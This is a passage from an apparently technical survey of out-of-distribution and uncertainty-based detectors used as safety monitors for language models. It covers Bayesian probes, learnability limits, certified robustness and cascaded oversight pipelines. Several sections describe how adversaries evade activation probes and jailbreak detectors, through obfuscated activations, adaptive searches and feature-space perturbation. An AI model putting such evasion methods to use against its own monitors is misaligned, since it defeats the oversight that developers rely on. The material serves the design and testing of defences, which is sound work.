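Li and colleagues also object to Bayesian methods and ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be the same as unfamiliarity.

They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a last-layer Laplace approximation on image features. As the training set grew, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier. Their score was the highest class probability after averaging over the posterior, which mixes the variance into the prediction. A monitor that uses the variance as a separate score may get a different result.

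The Laplace example from earlier shows why. It had 100 activations at (±1, 0), and 90% of them had the expected label. The table compares it with the same example using 10,000 activations.

| Activation | Latent variance, 100 examples | Latent variance, 10,000 examples | Softened score, 100 examples | Softened score, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| (5, 0) | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.9994 | 0.99998 |
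| (1, 50) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The objection is right about the softened score at (5, 0). With 10,000 examples, the variance is too small to affect that score, so the probe is as confident as an ordinary one. But the variance at (5, 0) is 25 times the variance at (1, 0) in both cases. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so it wouldn't change as the reference set grew, although the developer would have to lower the threshold.

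At (1, 50), even the softened score survives, because the extra examples still say nothing about the second weight.

This is only a partial defence, because real activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, and with enough examples even slight variation outweighs the prior. The ranking then becomes almost the same as that of the Mahalanobis distance, with the same weaknesses.

The posterior also covers only uncertainty about the weights. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes any uncertainty that further information could reduce. For example, a request to scan a computer network for weaknesses may stay ambiguous no matter how many examples a probe is trained on, but asking who owns the network could resolve the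 ambiguity.

### Proposals to model the inputs as well

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, agree with Li and colleagues that uncertainty about labels isn't enough. They prove that disagreement in an ensemble of M members can add at most log M to the entropy, so inputs with very different degrees of novelty may get similar scores. This limit matters less for a safety monitor because, with only two labels, the total entropy can't exceed 1 bit, and an ensemble of two can reach that.

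Their experiment is more relevant. They gave an ensemble of five networks a mixture of 80% familiar images and 20% photographs of house numbers, then discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty was a worse guide to which images to discard than aleatoric uncertainty or plain confidence. The best results came from multiplying the predicted probability by the input's true density, which a real system wouldn't know.

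Aldomà and colleagues therefore propose a third kind of uncertainty, "domain uncertainty", based on how probable the input is. They acknowledge that this probability is very hard to estimate for images and text. The bell-curve example shows that even a perfect estimate wouldn't always give the best detector.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) takes a related approach, computing a range of plausible probabilities for each input that widens when the input's features don't match those of the training examples. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected similar photographs of other kinds of object with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.918 for the best earlier method of this type. The paper says it doesn't claim to resolve the problem raised by Li and colleagues.

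The evidence on epistemic scores is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information, the measure of ensemble disagreement, separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably than the other measures tested, but notes that this result can depend on the kind of shift. Researchers often judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect OOD inputs, according to *probly* (2026), but if Li and colleagues are right, a good estimate could fail that test.

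### Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

Averaging over a posterior can also make predictions worse. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied image networks with an unusually accurate approximation of the posterior. A Bayesian network was over 5% more accurate than an ordinary one on familiar images, but on heavily pixelated images of the same kind its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

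In training images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the data contain no information about the weights attached to them. In ordinary training, the penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero, and the network ignores the corners. In a Bayesian neural network, these weights keep their prior distribution. If noise brightens the corners of a new image, each sampled network multiplies that noise by random weights and passes the result to later layers. The same happens in any direction along which the training data don't vary.

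Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression with a prior centred on zero, shifting an input away from the directions covered by the data raises the variance of the prediction but leaves its average unchanged. The variance of a Bayesian linear probe can therefore reveal an unfamiliar input without the average prediction changing. In a Bayesian probe built from a small neural network, the same shift can also change the average prediction, because of random weights in the first layer.

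Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy by using a prior with little variance in directions where the training data don't vary. If applied to a linear probe, that prior would remove most of the rise in variance that reveals an unfamiliar input. A developer may therefore need different priors for prediction and detection.

### What learning theory rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector trained only on familiar data can succeed in principle. They call the task learnable for a family of problems if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible on every problem in the family as it trains on more familiar examples.

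There is a proof that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone for all possible problems. One obstacle is overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Suppose 5% of familiar texts produce activations in some region, and some unfamiliar texts do too. Flagging every text in that region reduces total error only if enough unfamiliar texts land there, and familiar examples don't show how many do.

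Even if the two distributions are separate, a detector may not be able to tell them apart. A finite reference set leaves gaps, and a new activation in a gap could come from a rare familiar input or an unfamiliar one. For detectors based on standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that separation is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, because there are finitely many sequences of tokens. But there are so many possible prompts that we can infer almost nothing about a reference set of 85,000 conversations from a guarantee about unlimited data.

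Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more optimistic conclusions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by using a looser definition of learnability. Their definition lets the number of examples needed depend on the particular problem, instead of requiring one number that works for the whole family of problems.

| What the developer can assume | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one fixed number |
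|---|---|---|
| The distributions don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap of at least a known size between them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |

Far-OOD inputs can naturally be described as inputs separated from familiar ones by a minimum gap. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection works in this case, given enough data and some further conditions. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and whether they can be detected is still largely an open question.

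An activation monitor needs the gap to exist between activations, and completely different kinds of text can still produce overlapping activations, as the cats and dogs did. The theorems concern the worst case in each family, so they don't show that a particular monitor will fail. They do rule out a detector that works for every kind of shift, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

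### Novelty and unreliability

One reply to the critique is that a monitor has to detect whether its verdict is reliable, not whether the distribution has changed. For example, it may correctly classify a Swahili recipe as safe even if its training data contained no Swahili. Training on thousands of ambiguous cybersecurity requests, however, may not prevent it from misclassifying a similar one.

The earlier Bayesian regression example shows how a reliability score could differ from a novelty score. The activation (5, 0) is far from the data, but the probe's output there is almost ten standard deviations above zero, so the classification "harmful" is reliable if the relationship is linear. At (1, 5), the output is only a fifth of a standard deviation above zero, so the classification could easily be wrong. A novelty score might flag both activations, while a score that divides the output by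 its standard deviation would flag only the second.

Li and colleagues partly accept this reply, pointing out that in many applications a model should handle a mild covariate shift correctly instead of flagging it. Training for detection can conflict with this goal. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

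Tests on image models support treating the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the detection of wrong answers as separate goals. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on 56 models and reports that some were close to chance at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* found that the best uncertainty measure depends on the task. A developer deciding which predictions to trust should choose a measure that reflects how serious each kind of error is, and that measure may not be the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

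However, changing the goal doesn't remove the problem of missing features. If a classifier represents dogs with the same features as cats, it will call a dog a cat with high confidence and low variance, and its reliability score will be wrong too.

### From image classifiers to language models

For their one test on language, Li and colleagues used BART, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on uncertainty scores that let through 95% of familiar sentence pairs also let through 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

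This result confirms that uncertainty about labels is a poor sign of novelty in text. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so BART may have classified many of them correctly. The test doesn't show that the model's predictions were unreliable, and it didn't include any distance scores.

Missing features should be less of a problem for a probe on a general-purpose language model. The cat classifier learned its features from three classes, while a language model learns to predict text on almost every subject, and fitting a probe doesn't change the language model's activations. A guard model is closer to the image classifiers because its training can change the features. That isn't always harmful, since in tests by Feng and colleagues, distances worked better on the guard model's last token than on the pretrained model's.

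Irrelevant directions probably matter more. Chen and colleagues' comparison works much like the oracle test. On the same models, a linear probe trained on unsafe examples was almost perfect, while the Mahalanobis distance did clearly worse. The activations contained nearly all the information needed to recognise those harms, but the distance, fitted on safe text, gave too little weight to the relevant directions. Keeping more distinctions can make this worse by adding ways for harmless inputs to differ from the reference set.

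Broad pretraining may also make detectors look better in tests than they would be on something new. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for image models whose pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar categories, even though the models' accuracy on familiar images barely changed. Language models are trained on text about hate speech, jailbreaks and many forms of deception, which may be why their activations separate these harms so well. Detectors would not have that advantage with a kind of failure that nobody had written about.

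## Does detection hold up against an adversary?

The dog photographs and Swahili conversations in the earlier tests were not chosen to get past a monitor, and even the jailbreaks targeted the model's safety training instead. An adversary who suspects that a monitor is running can search for a harmful input that scores as familiar. A high average detection rate on the earlier tests gives no assurance against this, because the adversary chooses the input and needs only one that the monitor misses.

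### Average case and worst case

Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the possible rewordings of a harmful request. If an adversary tries 100 rewordings and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared detection of unfamiliar images before and after adversarial changes. They tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. The researchers then altered each unfamiliar image so that the network would rate it as familiar as possible, changing no pixel by more than 1% of its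 range, which is barely visible. AUROC fell to 0.110 for outlier exposure and 0.130 for the ordinary network, so outlier exposure no longer had an advantage.

An adversary can evade a monitor without raising its false positive rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) simulated an adversary by moving unfamiliar points towards their nearest familiar neighbours in a classifier's feature space. The detector caught 61.5% of the original points, 21.6% after they had moved a quarter of the way, and 0.4% after three quarters. Meanwhile, the false positive rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. The simulation moved the features directly, whereas a real adversary has to find an input that produces those features and still achieves the adversary's goal.

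Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that they evaded both probes and out-of-distribution detectors that read a language model's activations, but that doing so reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a manipulated input is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers have often assumed that detection is easier.

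The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x within distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which an adversary may have moved up to ε/2 away from x. If the detector gives a label, use it.
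2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so it is at most ε from x. Within that distance, every input the detector accepts gets the right label, so the search also returns the right label. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

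The search in step 2 covers too many inputs for anyone to run this classifier in practice. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He concludes that a strong claim about detection deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification. The argument isn't conclusive, because nobody has ruled out that unlimited computing power could produce much more robust classifiers.

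Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One was the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, whose results implied an accuracy of at least 81% on manipulated CIFAR-10 images, while the best robust classifier reached 59% at half the distance. Such results arose mainly because most of the papers tested a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Later work broke many of the 14 detectors.

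The theorem works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of tokens that an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces. Suppose a monitor can output "harmful", "harmless" or "unfamiliar", and its developer reports that no change of up to ten tokens makes it give a wrong label. That claim implies that a classifier exists that gives the right label after any change of up to five tokens. If the monitor raises the same alarm for "harmful" and "unfamiliar", the theorem isn't needed, because the monitor is already a classifier with two outputs. Claiming that it flags every disguised version of a harmful request is then a claim about robust classification.

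### Guarantees for a whole neighbourhood

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove a limit on the network's confidence that holds for every change to an unfamiliar image up to a given size, whereas a test can only show that particular attacks failed. They use interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values for each number in the network.

Suppose two pixels u and v each have a value of 0.5 and can change by 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If a unit computes 2u − v, its largest possible output is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and its smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, and so on to the end of the network. The final ranges give a limit D on how far any class's output can exceed another's. With ten classes, the confidence is then at most

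1 / (1 + 9e^(−D)),

which is 23% if D is 1 and 94% if D is 5.

The ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. If two units both output u, their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that such errors accumulate from layer to layer. For a normally trained network, the limit is so loose that it guarantees nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore developed GOOD, a method that makes the limit part of the training objective and lowers it on a large set of unrelated images.

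The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, again with photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar images. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven limit on confidence for each unfamiliar image instead of the actual confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, strongest attack found | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
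| GOOD, limit applied to the easiest 80% of unrelated images | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, limit applied to all of them | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The strongest guarantee made ordinary detection much worse. The tradeoff was much milder when the familiar images were house numbers, which look nothing like the unfamiliar photographs. In that case, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 0.973 for pixel changes three times as large, and its network's accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.5%.

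GOOD's limits become too loose for deeper networks, which reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It seems to lose no accuracy there only because every network in the comparison was fairly shallow. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) solved this problem by using two networks. A small network of five layers estimates the probability p that an image is familiar, and interval bounds limit only p. A full-sized classifier assigns the label, and its outputs don't have to be bounded. With ten classes, the combined confidence is at most 0.9p + 0.1, so if p can't exceed 0.2 anywhere in the neighbourhood of an image, the confidence can't exceed 28%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary network. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.533.

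That is a weak guarantee. Meinke and colleagues also acknowledge that no method at the time could usefully limit the share of altered images that get past a fixed threshold.

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) used randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. The average can't change quickly as the input changes, whatever the classifier's design, so the method also works for large networks. But it took 10,000 copies per image, and the guarantee covers only the averaged classifier and holds only with high probability. Their guaranteed AUROC compares the limits for unfamiliar images with the limits for familiar ones, rather than with the familiar images' actual confidence, so it isn't a true worst case.

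Other guarantees cover familiar images that an adversary has altered to get the wrong label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects every image close enough to a boundary between two classes. A small change can push an image only just across a boundary, so the detector catches every successful attack up to a chosen size, but it also rejects ordinary images near a boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, one version of the detector had a false positive rate of 93.6%, which fell to 32.2% after the network was retrained for robustness.

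### Why the guarantees don't carry over to text

A guarantee for images covers small pixel changes, which leave the content of the picture unchanged. Text has no equivalent set of small changes, because an adversary can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, while changing one digit can turn a safe dose into a lethal one. A guarantee for changes of up to five tokens would be true but would not cover a paraphrase that changes more.

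It is easy to give a guarantee for activations instead. If an activation moves by a distance r, the sum w·a in a linear probe changes by at most r times the length of w. A Mahalanobis distance changes by at most r/s, where s is the reference set's smallest standard deviation in any direction. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the activation (0, 2) had a Mahalanobis distance of 4. With an alarm threshold of 3, it stays flagged after any shift of less than 0.5. (In a real layer, s may be tiny, and so would be the guaranteed shift.)

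But an adversary writes text, and this calculation does not limit how far a rewording can move the activation. To find a limit, a developer would have to compute bounds through every layer of the language model before the monitor. Meinke and colleagues certified a network of five layers, whereas Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Franco and colleagues note that interval bounds become too wide to use in larger models. The image methods also need a large set of unrelated examples for training, and it is unclear which texts would represent harms that nobody has foreseen.

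### A Mahalanobis detector built to resist evasion

Without a proof, a developer can still choose measurements that are hard to fake. Derya and Sunar (2026) did this in *Revisiting JBShield*, where they rebuilt JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads activations. Their version measures the cosine of the angle between an activation and the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It takes this measurement for each of the last five tokens at three layers of Llama-3-8B, which gives 15 numbers per prompt.

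The detector fits one Gaussian to 100 harmless prompts and another to 100 plainly harmful ones. It scores a new prompt by the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two, so a prompt is suspicious if it resembles neither group. The 200 reference prompts include no jailbreaks.

Derya and Sunar tested the detector on 164 jailbreak prompts that the original JBShield had missed. It had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught all of them at a 5% false positive rate, but only 81% at a 1% rate. They also tested it on nine standard kinds of jailbreak at the 5% rate. It caught every example of five kinds and between 72% and 96% of three others, but only 58% of the ninth, which uses natural-sounding prompts.

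Derya and Sunar then tested an adversary that knew everything about the detector, including its threshold. It succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps as it did against the original JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the adversary's two goals, because stopping the model from refusing changes the same 15 numbers that must look normal to the detector. A detector that measures distance on raw activations lacks this protection, because those activations have many dimensions unrelated to refusal.

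The 7% could be higher under a different attack, since the adversary used only one type of automated search. The fluent prompts got past the detector 42% of the time without being designed to evade it, so a search for fluent prompts that also took account of the detector might do much better. All the results come from one model.

### Does Bayesian variance add robustness?

A Bayesian model would plausibly be uncertain about manipulated inputs. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives evidence for this, including a proof that idealised Bayesian networks avoid adversarial examples under certain conditions, and experiments in which such examples tended to have high uncertainty.

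In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined evidence that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial attacks. They found errors in the code behind several positive results, and the robustness disappeared once they fixed the errors. They then trained such networks with four methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate way to sample from a posterior. Simple attacks defeated all of them. The networks' uncertainty failed to reveal the manipulated images even when the attack targeted only the label. In tests that included unfamiliar kinds of images, attacks could make the networks reject mainly the familiar ones. *Attacking Bayes* also cites 2018 work by other researchers that attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier.

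The formula for a linear probe suggests the same conclusion. After training, the latent variance aᵀΣ_post a is a fixed function of the activation, and with ample data it ranks inputs in the same order as a Mahalanobis distance. Typical harmless examples have both a low harm score and a low variance, so an adversary who can imitate their activations passes both checks.

### What a credible test reports

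A robustness claim needs to specify what the adversary knows about the monitor, what they may change, and how many attempts they get. The test should then attack the whole monitor, including its unfamiliarity score. Meinke and colleagues found that two published image detectors were much less robust than reported when attacks were tailored to the defence.

The results should include recall and the false positive rate at the same threshold. Tramèr could not derive a useful limit on robustness from AUROC alone. For a language-model monitor, the harmless inputs should again include new kinds of text. An evasion should count only if the input still achieves the harmful goal.

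Guarantees should be reported separately from test results. Zhang and colleagues do this for their detectors, which rejected every attack they tried on one CIFAR-10 network, although the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. The gap between a guarantee and the strongest known attack also shows how uncertain a detector's worst-case performance is. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the combined detector by Meinke and colleagues has a worst-case AUROC between 0.533 (the guaranteed minimum) and 0.541 (under the strongest attack they found). ATOM is an earlier method without guarantees, and its worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.241.

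Derya and Sunar test against a fully informed adversary and report the cost of the attack and recall at two false positive rates, which is more than most studies report. But they drew their harmless test prompts from the same dataset as the reference set, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar harmless text is unknown.

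## How should an oversight pipeline use the signal?

An unfamiliarity score is better for choosing which conversations to examine more closely than for choosing which to block, because most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. The more conversations are flagged, the less closely a developer can examine each one. In a large service, where harm is rare, even an accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

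### Responses to an unfamiliar input

A pipeline can respond to a flag in four main ways.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the conversation | A harmless user gets no answer | Shuts out people whose language or topic is missing from the reference set |
| Ask a stronger model | Extra computation and a short delay | The stronger model may miss the same failure |
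| Send it to a person | Reviewing time and some of the user's privacy | Usually too slow to stop a live response |
| Log it for relabelling | Labelling work | Doesn't stop the harm |

It is hard to justify blocking an input only because it is unfamiliar. A service that blocked everything flagged by the distance-based monitor of Feng and colleagues would have been useless to Swahili speakers. Logging lets the first harmful conversation of a new kind go through, but it gives the developer examples to learn from, like the 20 Swahili conversations that removed most of that monitor's false alarms in the language.

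The best response also depends on the harm score. If a familiar input gets a high harm score, the probe is working on the kind of data it was fitted on, and blocking may be reasonable. If the input is unfamiliar, the harm score is unreliable whether it is high or low, so asking a stronger model makes more sense. The weighted sum that Feng and colleagues used doesn't separate these cases, because either score can make the total high. A pipeline that keeps the scores separate can respond to each differently, but it has to divide its budget for false alarms between them.

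A monitor that scores every token can also change its response partway through a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The researchers split each training conversation into short passages and labelled each one, so that the score would rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refused it. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional GPU reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%. However, the researchers generated the training and test data with the same automated attack system, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would catch attacks that nobody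 foresaw.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has an FPR of 1% and a recall of 45%, about the average that Feng and colleagues reached by adding the Mahalanobis distance to a guard model. A second monitor, with an FPR of 1% and a recall of 90%, then checks every flagged conversation.

| | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
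|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9,999 | 45 | 0.4% |
| After the second stage | About 100 | About 40 | 29% |

At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 800 hours to review the first stage's output and about 12 hours to review the second's.

Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful by the stage's recall divided by its false positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by 45, to about 1 to 222, and the second by 90, to about 1 to 2.5.

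The calculation uses an FPR of 1% for the second stage, which is optimistic because the harmless conversations that the first stage flags are the ones that look most harmful or unusual. If the second stage flagged 10% of them, about 1,000 false alarms would remain.

The second stage also can't recover the 55 harmful conversations that the first stage missed. To catch more, the developer has to loosen the first threshold. If the first stage flagged 10% of harmless conversations and caught 80% of harmful ones, the same second stage would catch 72 harmful conversations and leave about 1,000 false alarms. The stronger model would have to read 100,000 conversations instead of 10,000. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes in this way. Their probes had substantially better recall at an FPR of 20% to 40% than at 1%, and such a high rate is acceptable if a false alarm only triggers another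 check.

### Cascades in research and production

Researchers call this arrangement a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues built one by sending the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaging the model's score with the probe's. They used the median because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so 0.5 was not a reliable midpoint. A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as running that model on all of them. Even language models that did worse than the probe improved the results when combined with it, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No cascade beat the strongest language model, but some came close with a fraction of the compute.

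Half the conversations in those tests were high-stakes, so the median probably fell near the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic almost every conversation is harmless, so the median would be the score of a typical harmless one. A production cascade needs fixed thresholds instead.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for their probe, which detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system classifies a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends the requests in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The error rose again when the share of requests sent to the language model went above the best level.

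The two monitors had different weaknesses. The chosen probe missed 2% of requests disguised with existing jailbreaks and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 9% of the first group and 21% of the second. This is a good reason to combine them, but if the probe misses a disguised attack, the cascade can pass it without sending it to Flash.

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system runs a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, on the whole exchange. The final score is

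0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

where both scores are the raw values before the sigmoid. The probe therefore still has a say in the final decision.

The team ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 extra checks and 500 refusals. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

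The table compares four versions of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cost is relative to the oldest version.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
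| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two language models, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to read everything, and the probe removed nearly all of that. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

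The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous cascade's rate, that many attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The low refusal rate shows that the system would rarely interrupt users, but not how many harmful exchanges got through.

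Monitors other than linear probes can also add little computation. In 2025, Anthropic tested partly retrained copies of a model that reuse most of its activations. The best version needed one extra layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the model's computation. The researchers advised testing it against attackers who adapt to it before trusting that result.

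### Mistakes that never reach the second stage

All three cascades use the probe's own score to decide which inputs to escalate. This works for inputs whose scores are ambiguous or somewhat suspicious, but not for confident mistakes. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (−5, 0) was far from all the training data but still scored 0.00005, so no cascade based on that score would escalate it.

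The pipeline can also escalate conversations with high unfamiliarity scores to the stronger model. The developer can limit the cost by choosing what share of traffic to escalate. If the stronger model costs as much to run as the monitored one, escalating an extra 2% of conversations adds about 2% to the cost of the service.

The benefit depends on whether the second stage can recognise the new failure. If an unfamiliarity score had escalated every hidden tool call to the language model that Feng and colleagues prompted with written principles, that model would still have missed about 85% of them. To catch such failures, a developer may need people to review a sample of unfamiliar conversations, even if the stronger model finds nothing wrong with them.

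### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to minimise a weighted average of error rates. Kramár and colleagues did this, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much more acceptable it is to flag a question about hacking than a request for a recipe. But the method needs labelled attacks, so it can't account for kinds of attack that nobody has collected yet.

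Conformal calibration needs only familiar harmless examples that the developer didn't use to fit the monitor. For a target false alarm rate ε and M calibration examples, the rule is:

1. Compute the monitor's score for each calibration example and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold to the score in position k, where k is (1 − ε)(M + 1), rounded up.
3. Flag a new input if its score is above the threshold.

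With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 1% chance.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the monitor. It would hold even for a monitor that returned random numbers, which would have a recall of 1%. The rule therefore guarantees nothing about recall on new kinds of harm, or about new kinds of harmless inputs, whose scores may not rank like the calibration scores.

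Even on familiar traffic, the guarantee covers only the average false positive rate. In a test described below, a monitor that used only text had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. A developer who wants the same limit for every group of users has to calibrate on each group separately, which takes far more data.

### How many calibration examples are enough?

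The 1% in the conformal rule is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If a particular set happens to contain few high scores, the threshold will be too low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore uses a stricter rule that requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target.

Suppose a threshold really flags a share α of harmless inputs. The chance that it flags none of m independent examples is (1 − α)^m. To rule out a rate of α with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

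m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

| Target false alarm rate | Minimum number of harmless examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless calibration examples. Even a threshold that raised no alarms on those 23 could have a true false alarm rate of about 12%, so no threshold could be shown to meet even the 10% target. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao points out that the resulting false alarm rate of zero is not a success.

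Having more examples than these minimums allows a lower threshold. With exactly 59 examples, the threshold for 5% has to be the highest harmless score, which may be above most harmful scores. With 372 examples in another test, the rule allowed the threshold to be the twelfth-highest harmless score.

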